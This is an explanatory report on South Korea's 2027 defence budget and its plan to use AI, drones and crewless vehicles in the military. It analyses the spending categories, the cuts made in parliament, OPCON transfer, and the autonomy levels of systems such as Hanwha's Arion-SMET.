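# South Korea's 2027 plan to make its military a "smart, elite force" with AI

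## What Lee promised and what parliament passed

On 2 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung told South Korea's National Assembly, a single-chamber parliament, that his government would build manned-unmanned combined systems, in which people work together with crewless vehicles, drones or robots. He said it would use them to "rapidly transform our military into a smart, elite force", in the English wording of Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. On 2 December the Assembly passed the national budget for 2027, which gives defence 72.66 trillion won ($53.4 billion at 1,360 won to the dollar). That is 7.3 percent more than in 2026, and the first South Korean defence budget above 70 trillion won. The government presents the new kind of force as an answer to the shrinking number of young men it can call up, and links the larger defence budget to Lee's aim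 of taking over wartime command of South Korean troops from the United States.

### The sentence in the speech

The Korean phrase is 스마트 정예강군. 스마트 is the English word "smart" in Korean letters, 정예 means elite or hand-picked, and 강군 means a strong army. English versions of the November speech leave out "strong", but a translation of an earlier speech, printed by The Korea Times (2025), has "smart, elite, strong force". Lee's term for the change, 대전환 ("great transition"), is also grander than the verb in the English versions. He used the same term that day for his main economic theme, the move from growth for a few to growth for all.

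The AI clause comes at the end of a long sentence, which 이 (2026) quotes in full in *李대통령, 국회서 820조 예산안 시정연설*, a report for the news site Insight. Lee first promised to secure the forces South Korea needs for an early return of wartime command, then nuclear-powered submarines, then the KF-21, a South Korean-designed fighter jet, and only then turned to robots and drones. He gave no date for the transition and no number of robots, drones or soldiers. Nearby in the speech, he promised that the government would raise the pay of junior officers and sergeants to around 3 million won ($2,200) a month, as 채 (2026) noted in *성장이냐 분배냐 낡은 이분법적 논쟁서 벗어나야*.

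Spending in the September budget proposal, which Lee was defending, followed a similar order. 최 (2026), in *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영*, listed the main items for the news site iNews24. Funding for KF-21 production would rise from 1.4 trillion won to 3.3 trillion ($2.4 billion), and the manned-unmanned combined systems would get 1.2 trillion ($880 million). The submarine would be funded in a defence budget for the first time, at 96.6 billion won ($71 million). That is a small sum for a warship, but the government does not expect to launch the first boat until the mid-2030s. The KF-21 is much further along, with the air force due to have 40 jets armed for air combat by 2028 and 80 more that can also strike ground targets by 2032.

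By then, Lee had been making the AI promise for over a year. In September 2025 he wrote on Facebook that 50 soldiers with the right machines could handle tens of thousands of enemy troops. These included armed drones and combat robots able to detect, decide, aim and fire on their own. According to Asia Business Daily's *From a Manpower-Heavy Army of the Past*, he wanted to reorganise a "conscription-based, manpower-heavy force" into a specialised one. Ten days later, on Armed Forces Day, he made the smart, elite force the first of three promises on defence and said he would ask for 8.2 percent more defence money for 2026. In 2026 he asked for another 8.2 percent increase. The November speech renewed this commitment but left out the claim about 50 soldiers.

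### Conscripts, North Korea and the American command

South Korea drafts men, while women can volunteer as officers or sergeants. Men take a medical examination in the year they turn 19, and most begin service in their early twenties. They serve 18 months in the army or marines, 20 in the navy or 21 in the air force. Men graded unfit for active duty usually do social service work in public institutions. Conscientious objectors work in prisons for 36 months. After discharge, men stay in the reserves for eight years and report for periodic training.

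These short terms are why the birth rate matters so much to the generals. Army conscripts leave after 18 months, so the army must replace its privates and corporals about that often, and a fall in births reduces their numbers about two decades later with very little to soften the effect. The same fall would shrink a force of long-serving professionals more slowly.

South Korea has a military draft because of North Korea. The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 ended in an armistice, and the two states never signed a peace treaty. They face each other across a demilitarised zone about four kilometres wide. The North has more than a million people under arms and artillery within range of Seoul, and it has tested nuclear devices six times since 2006. It is also very poor. In his budget speech of November 2025, Lee said the South's defence spending was 1.4 times the North's entire annual economic output,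 according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Delivers Budget Policy Speech at National Assembly on the 4th*. He concluded that relying on outsiders for defence was a question of national pride. The comparison is a weaker measure of the military balance than it seems, because conventional spending does not cancel out nuclear weapons.

Shortly before the November speech, North Korea tested a precision-guided torpedo system and an intermediate-range hypersonic missile and said that both used AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It is unclear what North Korea meant by "AI", which could be software that identifies a ship from a sonar signal, a route planner, or nothing significant. Still, the claims give South Korea a reason to treat AI as a contest with the North as well as a remedy for its own shortage of recruits.

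South Korea's other protection is its alliance with the United States. The two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in 1953, and Washington has in recent years kept about 28,500 troops in the country. It also promises to defend the South with its nuclear weapons if necessary. Unusually, an American general would direct the South Korean units assigned to the allies' joint command in a war. This authority, called operational control or OPCON, covers assigning units missions, moving them and combining them with other forces, but not pay, promotion or discipline. President Syngman Rhee handed control of South Korea's forces to the American general leading the United Nations side in July 1950, three weeks into the Korean War. In 1978 it passed to the Combined Forces Command, a joint headquarters led by an American general with a South Korean deputy. Seoul took back control in peacetime in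 1994, but not in wartime.

OPCON transfer is meant to end that. The Combined Forces Command would remain and American troops would not have to leave, but a South Korean general would lead the command, with an American as deputy. In October 2025, Lee described the goal as South Korea using the alliance as a basis to "take the lead in the combined defense posture", according to The Korea Times' *President emphasizes recovery of OPCON, defense budget boost on Armed Forces Day* (2025).

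The allies first set OPCON transfer for 2012, then for 2015, and in 2014 they replaced fixed dates with three conditions. South Korea must have the military capabilities to lead a combined defence, the allies must be able to answer the North's nuclear and missile threat, and the security situation in the region must allow the change. South Korean governments can work towards the first condition by buying equipment, so their budgets often mention OPCON transfer. Lee's government wants to complete the transfer before his term ends in 2030.

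### The 21.3 trillion won for AI and chips

Lee's speech also included a second AI promise, involving a much larger sum. The September proposal had 21.3 trillion won ($15.7 billion) for AI and computer chips, nearly double the 2026 amount. Hürriyet Daily News combined this increase and the military pledge in its opening sentence, which described the president as "pledging to use the technology" to remake the armed forces, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the AI and chip money was for the military.

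The spending is mainly industrial policy. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026), Lee said the money would go to AI and to "three megaprojects": semiconductors, physical AI (AI that senses and acts in the world through robots, vehicles or drones) and AI data centres. He had presented the megaprojects on 29 June at a public briefing with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, whose companies make most of the country's memory chips. Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, put their full cost at 1,558 trillion won ($1.1 trillion) and said they were meant to turn three provincial regions into hubs for advanced industry. The state's 21.3 trillion won for a single year is small next to that total, so it looks like private companies will have to do most of the spending.

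Does any of it reach the military? In the speech Lee named several of the investments in AI and chips:

- 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) to develop a Korean AI model of world-leading quality
- 2.1 trillion ($1.5 billion) for electricity, water and industrial sites
- 2 trillion ($1.5 billion) for chip production, including a new cluster in the southwest
- 500 billion ($370 million) to try out physical AI in eight public and private fields

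None of these appears to be a military project. Together they come to 9.3 trillion won, less than half of the total. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) reports 12 trillion won ($8.8 billion) for "public AI" and a home-grown model. "Public AI" could cover tax offices and hospitals, as well as the defence ministry's own software. The eight fields for physical AI might also include defence.

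Some overlap is therefore possible, but it is probably small. Even if the government had counted the whole 1.2 trillion won for manned-unmanned combined systems under both headings, the overlap would be under 6 percent of the 21.3 trillion. The army may also gain indirectly, from better Korean chips and models that it can later buy. But money spent on data centres does not buy patrol robots, so the two sums should not be added together or treated as interchangeable.

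The defence ministry also published a figure of 21.3 trillion won, the same amount as the AI and chip money but for a different purpose. The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026) gives it as the amount in the September proposal for capabilities that OPCON transfer requires. This money does belong to the defence budget, and the growth rates show that the two sums are separate. The OPCON money rose about 15 percent from 18.6 trillion won in 2026, while the AI and chip money nearly doubled. All force improvement spending, the part of the defence budget that develops and buys weapons, came to 22.7 trillion won ($16.7 billion) in the September proposal. If the 21.3 trillion is mostly weapons money, then almost all of South Korea's weapons spending counts as preparation for the transfer.

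After the budget passed, the ministry gave a much smaller figure of 11.9 trillion won ($8.8 billion) for OPCON transfer and self-reliant defence, up 32.1 percent. The ministry must have defined the category differently, not lost half the programme to parliamentary cuts, because that increase implies about 9 trillion won in 2026, compared with 18.6 trillion in the earlier count.

### From the cabinet to the vote

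On 1 September the cabinet approved a proposed budget of 820.9 trillion won ($604 billion), 12.8 percent more than in 2026, including 73.28 trillion ($53.9 billion) for defence. Operating spending, which covers people, upkeep, training and supplies, was to grow by 5.9 percent to 50.0 trillion ($36.8 billion), and force improvement spending by 13.8 percent. The remaining half a trillion was for the agency that handles the draft. Under this proposal, defence spending would have risen from 2.28 to 2.33 percent of economic output. The government has said it will reach 3.5 percent by 2035, in line with the Trump administration's demand that allies pay more for their own defence.

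| | 2026 budget | September proposal | Enacted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All government spending (trillion won) | about 728 | 820.9 | 825.0 |
| Defence (trillion won) | 67.70 | 73.28 | 72.66 |
| Rise in defence over 2026 | | 8.2% | 7.3% |

On 2 November Lee took the proposal to parliament and asked for a vote by the legal deadline of 2 December. Members of the People Power Party, the main opposition, protested as he arrived. Yi (2026) reports in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget* that they were protesting against the national debt and the government's proposed Future Response Fund of 162.3 trillion won ($119 billion). The fund would collect the extra tax revenue from the chip boom and spend it on young people, new industries, the regions and education, with a reserve for years when revenue drops.

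The fund remained the main dispute. The People Power Party wanted to use the windfall to pay down government debt, while Lee's Democratic Party defended the fund as investment, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). In a last-minute deal, the parties kept the fund but cut its planned spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion ($28.7 billion). They also lowered the share of that spending that the government may change without asking parliament from 30 percent to 20 percent.

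Parliament passed the budget late on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the September proposal and added 10.3 trillion, bringing the total to 825 trillion won ($607 billion). Both large parties claimed success, but Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that disputed items had gone to an inner committee that keeps no transcript, and that the leaders of the two big parties had finished the negotiations in private (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*). If he is right, there is no public record of why disputed items were raised or cut.

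Parliament set the 2027 defence budget at 72.6559 trillion won (김, 2026, *국방예산 첫 70조 돌파*), 621.8 billion won ($457 million) less than the September proposal. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026) attributes the cut mainly to the exchange rate. South Korea buys many of its weapons abroad, and the won had gained against the dollar, so the same purchases cost fewer won. Most of the drop in budget growth from 8.2 to 7.3 percent is therefore a saving on price and is little indication of how much equipment the military will get.

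To speed up the removal of a military airport from Gwangju, in the southwest, lawmakers also added 192.6 billion won ($142 million) to the September proposal. The air force's 1st Fighter Wing will move temporarily to three other bases so that a semiconductor cluster can be built on the site.

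## How much of the defence budget is AI spending

The enacted budget gives 721.3 billion won ($530 million), about 1 percent of all defence spending, to the defence ministry's category for AI and manned-unmanned systems. Adding everything the ministry counts as drone and counter-drone work, without subtracting any overlap, brings the share to just over 2 percent. Neither category is an exact measure of AI spending, because both include machines that may contain very little AI and leave out AI that the military buys under other headings.

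### The official totals

The figures in the news come from several different counts, some of which cover the same projects.

| Billion won | 2026 budget | September proposal | Enacted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, robot and drone systems (government's broad count) | about 800 | about 1,200 (+50%) | – |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems (defence ministry) | 496.8 | 772.7 (+55.5%) | 721.3 (+45.2%) |
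| Drones and counter-drone work (defence ministry) | about 679 | 806.1 (+19%) | 774.6 (+14.1%) |
| Drones and counter-drone work (budget ministry) | 369.1 | 601.5 (+63%) | – |

The government announced 1.2 trillion won ($880 million) for AI with its September proposal, using a broad count. Two days later the defence ministry gave a narrower figure of 772.7 billion won ($568 million), according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The 721.3 billion won enacted in December, reported by 이 (2026) in *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*, uses the same narrower count. Parliament therefore cut AI spending by less than 7 percent. Comparing the enacted figure with the 1.2 trillion won would wrongly suggest a 40 percent cut.

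The drone figures have the same problem. *드론·대드론에 8000억…한국군 중복투자 우려* (박, 2026) put the September total for the defence ministry and the state's arms-buying agency at 806.1 billion won ($593 million), up 19 percent. *정부, K-드론 키운다…3691억→6015억 '마중물'* (손, 2026) reported the budget ministry's count for the same year as 601.5 billion won ($442 million), up 63 percent. If the smaller count sits wholly inside the larger one, spending on the projects that only the larger one includes fell by about a third, from 310 billion won to 205 billion. The 63 percent rise would then partly reflect which projects the budget ministry chose to count.

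### What the categories contain

After the broad total of 1.2 trillion won, 최 lists 50 billion won ($37 million) to improve the surveillance system along the GOP, the guarded fence line near the border, and 169.9 billion won ($125 million) for robots that find and clear explosives. Together, these two items make up 18 percent of the total. The ministry's narrower category probably includes the same robots, because 함 (2026), in *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파*, mentions them together with walking robots when explaining how the ministry will spend its money for unmanned forces. If so, they accounted for more than a fifth of the ministry's AI category in September.

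The category seems better described as spending on crewless equipment, some of which uses AI. A soldier can steer a bomb-clearing robot by remote control, for example, with little or no AI.

The drone category is also a mixture. It covers swarm research, small attack drones, a programme to train 500,000 "drone warriors", and shooting down or jamming hostile drones. In the budget ministry's September breakdown, counter-drone items come to 206.5 billion won ($152 million), over twice the 2026 amount and about a third of the ministry's drone total. Drone training gets 88.2 billion won ($65 million), nearly double the 47.9 billion won ($35 million) for strike drones.

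It is unclear from the budget figures how much the AI and drone categories overlap. The ministry's two September figures add up to 1.579 trillion won, well above the broad count of 1.2 trillion that is supposed to cover AI, robots and drones. One explanation is that about 380 billion won of projects appear in both categories. Another is that the categories hardly overlap and the broad count leaves out counter-drone work. Taking the budget ministry's drone total, removing the counter-drone items and adding the AI category gives 1.168 trillion, which rounds to 1.2 trillion. Both explanations also fit the 2026 figures.

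If the two categories had no projects in common, they would total 1,496 billion won ($1.1 billion) in the enacted budget, or 2.1 percent of defence spending. If one included almost all of the other's projects, the total would be around 775 billion won, or 1.1 percent. 박 also raised a separate concern about duplication, that the armed forces are buying several drones that do similar jobs.

Some AI spending falls outside both categories, or may do:

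- The enacted budget has 56.5 billion won ($42 million) for new work on military chips, which 이 describes as the brains of AI weapons.
- A new project to try out physical AI in transport, base security and the handling of dangerous materials gets 28.5 billion ($21 million). It may or may not be part of the 721.3 billion.
- The military's ordinary computing budget was 833.3 billion ($613 million) in 2026, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. That is more than the whole AI category, and some of the software it pays for could use AI.

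Adding the chips and the physical AI trials to the ministry's category only raises its share of the defence budget from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Including the computing budget could raise it more, but most of that money presumably goes on networks, computers and routine software. Spending on AI built into large weapons is even harder to separate, because nobody publishes how much of a fighter jet's price goes on its software.

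### Fighter jets, rockets and OPCON transfer

The AI category is growing by 45.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the whole defence budget, but from a low base. Its increase of 224.5 billion won ($165 million) is 4.5 percent of the 4.95 trillion won ($3.6 billion) by which defence spending will rise in 2027. If both growth rates continued every year, which is a generous assumption for the AI category, it would not reach 5 percent of the defence budget until 2033.

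Under the September proposal, production funding for the KF-21 fighter was to rise by 1.9 trillion won ($1.4 billion), about seven times the proposed increase for the AI category and a third of the whole proposed increase in defence spending. Of the 3.3 trillion won for the jet, 150 billion ($110 million) was to start the second production run while the first was still under way.

The September proposal raised spending on unguided 230-millimetre rockets for the Chunmoo, a truck-mounted launcher, from 180.3 billion won to 550.4 billion ($405 million). This increase was larger than the one for AI and manned-unmanned systems. The proposal also raised spending on equipment that special forces use to get behind enemy lines, from 9.8 billion won to 134.8 billion ($99 million). The government justified both increases as preparation for OPCON transfer.

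The nuclear-powered submarine is the only prestige project that costs less than AI for now, with a budget one-eighth the size of the AI category in the September proposal. But a yearly budget covers only the payments due that year, not a project's full cost. This also affects the figures for crewless systems. The army plans a 500 billion won ($370 million) follow-up to its first unmanned ground vehicles, but almost none of that spending falls in 2027.

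The enacted budget gives 11.92 trillion won to OPCON transfer and self-reliant defence, a category that includes the KF-21 and the submarine. That is over 16 times the amount for the AI category, and growth in OPCON transfer and self-reliant defence accounts for 59 percent of the total rise in defence spending. The defence ministry's stated priorities follow a similar order. *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (Arthur, 2026) lists Korean-led defence first among eight priorities in its summary of the September plan, ahead of the shift to unmanned technology.

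Shares of spending are an imperfect guide to what the military can do. Software and small drones are cheap next to jets, so 1 percent of the budget could change how an infantry unit works without visibly changing the totals. The figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that the whole force is changing rapidly. The ministry spent 23.7 trillion won ($17.4 billion) on personnel in 2026, and the enacted AI category for all of 2027 would cover 11 days of that spending.

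### Why the AI category shrank by 51 billion won

Parliament cut 814.4 billion won ($599 million) from the September defence proposal and added 192.6 billion won ($142 million). The stronger won accounts for 468.9 billion won ($345 million), or 58 percent, of the cuts, because the government had planned its foreign purchases at 1,490 won to the dollar and parliament used 1,360. That difference of 130 won per dollar implies that the proposal included about $3.6 billion of purchases priced in dollars.

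The other 345.5 billion won ($254 million) of cuts came from the projects themselves. Parliament added 92.5 billion won ($68 million) to move air force units out of Gwangju and 37.7 billion won ($28 million) to compensate people who live with military noise. It also raised funding for drone swarm research from 100 million won to 15.1 billion won ($11 million).

These changes did not fall evenly:

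| Billion won | September proposal | Enacted budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defence spending | 73,277.7 | 72,655.9 | −0.8% |
| Operating spending | 50,041.6 | 49,844.6 | −0.4% |
| Force improvement spending | 22,711.2 | 22,286.4 | −1.9% |
| OPCON transfer and self-reliant defence | about 12,170 | 11,922.4 | −2.0% |
| Drones and counter-drone work | 806.1 | 774.6 | −3.9% |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems | 772.7 | 721.3 | −6.7% |

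The AI category lost 51.4 billion won ($38 million), a cut more than three times as deep as the one to weapons spending overall. The drone category lost 31.5 billion won even though swarm research gained 15 billion, so other drone projects must have lost about 46 billion in total.

The won's rise cannot easily explain the 6.7 percent fall in the AI category. It makes dollar purchases 8.7 percent cheaper, so they would have to make up about three quarters of the category to cause a fall that large. That seems unlikely, because the category includes guard systems and robots from South Korean companies. Some projects almost certainly lost funding for other reasons.

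The GOP surveillance system is the most likely source of the missing 51 billion won. According to the headline of 박 (2026), *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*, which covers the defence committee's vote of 16 November, funding for the GOP and attack drones was cut while the KF-21 and Apache helicopters got more. The GOP upgrade had 50 billion won in the September proposal, so a deep cut there could account for much of the missing money. The ministry, as 함 reports, gave an explanation only for the defence budget as a whole, and mentioned only the exchange rate and the conditions for carrying out projects. Those conditions could include a late contract, a failed test or a project that was not ready to spend its money.

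The committee voted to add a net 1.42 trillion won ($1.0 billion) to the September proposal, including about 800 billion won for force improvement. Because it was adding money overall, its cuts to the GOP and attack drones look like doubts about those particular projects rather than general austerity. Later stages of the negotiations reversed the entire increase and then cut further, a swing of about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) in just over two weeks.

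The government had also cut requested funding for unmanned projects before parliament saw the proposal. According to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026), the arms-buying agency had asked for 62.5 billion won ($46 million) for an unmanned ground vehicle, coastal surveillance drones and drones that fire rifles, but the government included only 4.9 billion ($3.6 million). These cuts of nearly 58 billion won were larger than parliament's later cut to the AI category. The government included 38.4 billion won ($28 million) of the 40.3 billion requested for foreign-made attack drones.

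Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of the defence committee, said the government had been slow to respond to the need for unmanned systems. But at least some of the cuts are defensible, since the same report says delays followed when systems failed to meet performance requirements. Full funding would not make a delayed project ready sooner, and the money would probably go unspent. If these failures are the main reason for the cuts, the pace of the transformation seems to depend more on working equipment than on willingness to pay for it.

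### Two figures for the 2026 budget

Official sources give South Korea's 2026 defence budget as both 65.86 trillion won ($48.4 billion) and 67.70 trillion won ($49.8 billion). Both figures are correct, because the government is changing how it reports defence spending. From 2027 it will report "total expenditure", which combines operating spending, force improvement spending and the administration of the draft. It has recalculated the 2026 budget in the same way so that the two years can be compared.

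| 2026 budget, trillion won | Older basis | Total expenditure basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating spending | 45.90 | 47.23 |
| Force improvement spending | 19.97 | 19.95 |
| Draft administration | not included | 0.52 |
| Total | 65.86 | 67.70 |

The draft agency accounts for only 0.52 trillion won ($380 million) of the 1.84 trillion won gap. Most of the rest comes from a higher figure for operating spending. The ministry's older table compares defence with the government's "general" budget of 507.6 trillion won, not with all government spending of about 728 trillion won. The extra operating money therefore probably comes from special accounts and funds outside the general budget. Weapons spending is almost the same under both measures.

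Mixing the two overstates the increase. Comparing the enacted 72.66 trillion won with 65.86 trillion gives a rise of 10.3 percent, when the real increase is 7.3 percent. The change also makes passing 70 trillion won a little less impressive. 이 links that milestone to the new method, but the method was probably not decisive, because the 2027 budget would still be about 70.8 trillion won without the 1.84 trillion that the method added in 2026.

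### Two figures for OPCON transfer

Figures for the September proposal can mislead in a similar way. The 21.3 trillion won for OPCON transfer that The Korea Times reported on 1 September covers a longer list of projects than the 11.92 trillion in the enacted budget. Two days later, the ministry used the shorter list when it announced 12.17 trillion won ($8.9 billion), according to *South Korea's defence budget to exceed USD50 billion for first time*, an analysis by Nishanth P and Sankar for the defence publisher Janes.

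That figure was up 35 percent on 2026, which implies the same 2026 base as the enacted figure, about 9.0 trillion won. Parliament therefore cut OPCON-related spending by about 250 billion won ($180 million). A comparison with the longer list would wrongly suggest a cut of 9.4 trillion won.

The shorter list is more informative because the longer one adds up to nearly as much as all force improvement spending. But the shorter list includes the KF-21 and the submarine, so it also covers much more than the command arrangements.

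### The goal of 3.5 percent of the economy

If the government intends to spend 3.5 percent of economic output on defence by 2035, the AI category could grow a great deal without taking money from jets or soldiers. But the 2027 budget raises defence spending's share of output too slowly to reach that level. Under the September proposal's economic forecast, the enacted budget equals 2.31 percent of output, up from 2.28 percent in 2026. Reaching 3.5 percent by 2035 would require an average increase of 0.15 percentage points a year after 2027, about five times the increase in this budget.

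A defence budget of 3.5 percent of the 2027 economy would be about 110 trillion won ($81 billion), 37 trillion more than parliament approved. The amount needed to meet the target will rise as the economy grows. To meet it, defence spending would have to grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than the economy until 2035.

Recent budgets suggest the target will be hard to reach. On the older accounting basis, defence spending stayed between 2.32 and 2.37 percent of GDP from 2022 to 2026, even though the budget grew by 3.1 to 7.5 percent a year. The 2026 share is 2.37 percent in the older table but 2.28 percent in the newer figures, even though the newer defence total is larger, so the estimate of GDP must have risen by more than 6 percent between the two calculations. Faster growth brings the government more tax revenue, but it also raises the spending needed to meet a target set as a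 share of GDP.

Janes forecasts that the core defence budget will pass $100 billion by the early 2030s. At 1,360 won to the dollar, that is 136 trillion won. Reaching it by 2033 would require increases of about 11 percent every year, more than the 8.2 percent that Lee's government requested for 2027, which was itself the largest rise since 2008.

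## Drones and robots working with soldiers

The September proposal included 169.9 billion won ($125 million) for robots that find and clear explosives, more than for any other crewless machine with published 2027 funding. These robots, which soldiers steer by remote control, are among the simplest of those machines. The machines that rely most on AI are mostly prototypes or research projects, and several have no published funding for 2027.

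In a manned-unmanned combined system (유무인 복합체계), people and crewless machines share a task, with or without AI. A drone is part of such a system if it sends live video to a squad that moves or fires based on the footage. A drone that films a valley for analysts to study the next day is hardly part of one.

### Three levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a machine does without instructions from a person. Three levels cover most of the machines in South Korea's plans:

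- **Remote-controlled:** a person steers the machine throughout, usually by watching its camera.
- **Self-navigating:** the machine finds its own way to a place that a person has chosen, or follows a person. It may point out possible targets, but a person decides whether to attack.
- **Self-targeting:** the machine searches an area, identifies a target with its own sensors and attacks without asking.

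Many machines can switch between levels of autonomy, and the level does not show how much AI they use. An aircraft can fly between points on a map with ordinary autopilot software, while a drone that a soldier steers by hand may use AI to outline vehicles on the screen. Machines rely on AI most when they have to interpret camera images, for example to avoid a ditch or tell a tank from a tractor.

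| System | 2027 funding (billion won) | Maker | Stage | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive-clearing robots | 169.9 (September proposal) | Hanwha makes this type | In service | Remote-controlled |
| Medium-altitude reconnaissance drone | 61.1 (enacted) | Korean Air | Entering service | Self-navigating, with a crew on the ground |
| Drone swarms | 15.1 (enacted) | – | Research | Self-navigating, possibly self-targeting |
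| Squad attack drones | No separate sum | – | Purchase planned | Probably remote-controlled |
| Arion-SMET ground vehicle | No separate sum | Hanwha Aerospace | Deliveries 2027–2028 | Self-navigating |
| LOWUS aircraft | No separate sum | Korean Air | Demonstrator, joint flight due by 2027 | Self-navigating |
| Medium-sized attack drone | No separate sum | State laboratory and Korean Air | Development | Self-targeting |

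### The funded projects

The explosive-clearing robot lets a soldier inspect and dispose of a bomb from a distance. With a different attachment, it can also look for landmines (BizHanKook, *Armed Forces Day Highlights 'Unmanned Assets'*). Hanwha, South Korea's largest arms maker, offers such robots alongside its reconnaissance and transport vehicles (김, 2026, *정찰·수송·폭발물 제거 '무인화'… 한화, 육군 넘어 글로벌 조준*). The military was already using explosive-clearing robots by September 2025 (Samil PwC, 2025, *사람 없는 전장, 기술이 싸우는 미래*), so the 2027 money presumably buys more of them. The robot does not replace the soldier, because someone trained in bomb disposal still has to operate it.

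The medium-altitude reconnaissance drone is a large aircraft that can watch North Korea for long periods. The enacted budget gives it 61.1 billion won ($45 million), which is one year's instalment. Samil PwC puts the price of one American MQ-9 Reaper, a broadly similar aircraft, at $30 million. 이 lists the drone with the projects for OPCON transfer and self-reliant defence, as a way to deter the North's nuclear weapons and missiles. A crew on the ground directs the flight, and analysts study the pictures. AI could help them by picking out missile launchers, but the aircraft would be useful without it.

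Swarm research is the funded project that depends most on software. Drones in a swarm share their positions and divide up the work, so one person can command the whole group instead of steering each aircraft. The software has to prevent collisions, cover gaps when a drone is lost and keep the group together when radio contact is poor. Parliament raised funding for swarm research to 15.1 billion won ($11 million). The money is for research and development, so troops will not be using the results in 2027. Whether a swarm selects its own targets depends on what it carries and what its operators allow.

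The enacted budget also covers attack drones for squads but lists no separate amount for them. Each drone carries a small explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits the target. Pilots in Ukraine usually steer such drones by video. The South Korean ones will probably work similarly, perhaps with software that keeps a chosen target in view for the last few seconds of flight.

In June the ministry announced a plan to buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones. Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* that they include short-range reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. The September proposal includes 47.9 billion won for strike drones, which would be only 2.4 million won ($1,800) per drone if it had to cover all 20,000. The ministry will therefore have to choose very simple drones or spread the purchase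 over several years.

More capable attack drones are in development. The Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory, and Korean Air have built small and medium-sized models with triangular wings like those of the Iranian Shahed drones that Russia uses. The small model works in pairs: a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and a strike drone then takes off to hit it. The military displayed both models on Armed Forces Day in October 2025, and BizHanKook later reported that the medium-sized one uses AI to recognise targets and can attack them by itself. This is the clearest case of a self-targeting weapon in South Korea's plans. The ministry also wants to speed up the programme for K-LUCAS, a long-range attack drone, by simplifying its requirements.

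Walking robots are at an earlier stage. The army tested four-legged robots from Hyundai Rotem and Rainbow Robotics for counter-terrorism work in August 2024, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis reposted as *Corea del Sur impulsa la integración de sistemas de uso militar*. In July 2026 the navy tested a humanoid robot as a helmsman for the first time. 함 reported that the ministry plans to keep adding legged robots. The ministry also wants them for general outposts (GOP).

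### Hanwha's ground vehicle

The Arion-SMET is the first multipurpose crewless ground vehicle that the South Korean military has chosen to buy. It is electric, carries about 450 kilograms and has a 7.62-millimetre machine gun on a remote-controlled mount. Its uses include carrying supplies and wounded soldiers, watching an area and supporting infantry with fire. Hanwha Aerospace signed the production contract on 4 September, and deliveries to army and marine infantry units begin in 2027, according to *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026).

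According to *1년 표류 끝···한화에어로 軍 무인차 사업자 선정* (이, 2026), the whole programme is worth 49.63 billion won ($36 million), and deliveries run until 2028. The 2027 budget presumably includes an instalment, because the first vehicles are due that year, but neither the ministry's headline figures nor the main press accounts give one. Even the full price would be under 7 percent of the enacted AI category.

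Development began in 2016, so the vehicle will have taken 11 years to reach the troops. That is less than the 14-year average that Samil PwC gives for South Korean weapons, but more than twice the government's five-year target for urgent projects. A dispute over testing, described in *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정* (최, 2026), caused more than a year of the delay. The arms-buying agency planned to measure the range, speed, load and control distance of Hanwha's vehicle and its rival, Hyundai Rotem's HR-Sherpa, but would give no credit for results better than the figures in each company's written proposal.

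Hyundai Rotem wanted the measured results to count in full, since each company had produced its proposal figures in its own tests under different conditions. It also complained that Hanwha had taken away one of its two test vehicles for more than a year, which would have given Hanwha time to improve it. Hanwha said it had used the vehicle for outside events and had not tampered with it. Hyundai Rotem did not agree to take part in the tests until April 2026, and the agency chose Hanwha on 16 July.

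Hyundai Rotem's objection to the scoring had some merit. Such a cap rewards a company for promising a lot, if its vehicle can deliver, and penalises one that made a cautious estimate. But it also stops a company from winning with a test vehicle better than the one it offered to sell.

Published figures for the Arion-SMET's top speed range from 43 to 60 kilometres per hour. The lowest comes from the report on its selection and the highest from a company demonstration, while the figure for paved roads is 50. The figures may refer to different versions or surfaces. Most public information about the vehicle comes from its maker.

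The Arion-SMET covers the first two levels on the scale of autonomy. An operator can steer it from over 10 kilometres away, or it can follow a soldier, drive between points on a map or take supplies to a set destination. If it loses radio contact, it drives back along its earlier route.

AI also helps with the gun. The cameras can see up to 5 kilometres by day and 3 at night, and the software picks out and tracks possible targets. A Hanwha manager said that going from searching for a target to prompting the operator to fire now takes around five seconds, down from about 30 (최, 2026, *병사 대신 먼저 달린다⋯우리 군 '무인전투차량' 아리온스멧 공개*). A person still has to confirm that the target is hostile and decide whether to shoot.

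The drop from 30 seconds to five is a company claim, and accuracy matters as much as speed. A system that mistakes a farmer for a soldier in five seconds is worse than one that takes 30 seconds and gets it right, and an operator under fire may have little time to check. Hanwha also says the vehicle completed the military's selection tests without a mechanical failure. That is good evidence that the vehicle is sturdy, but it does not show how well the software recognises people in smoke, rain or thick vegetation.

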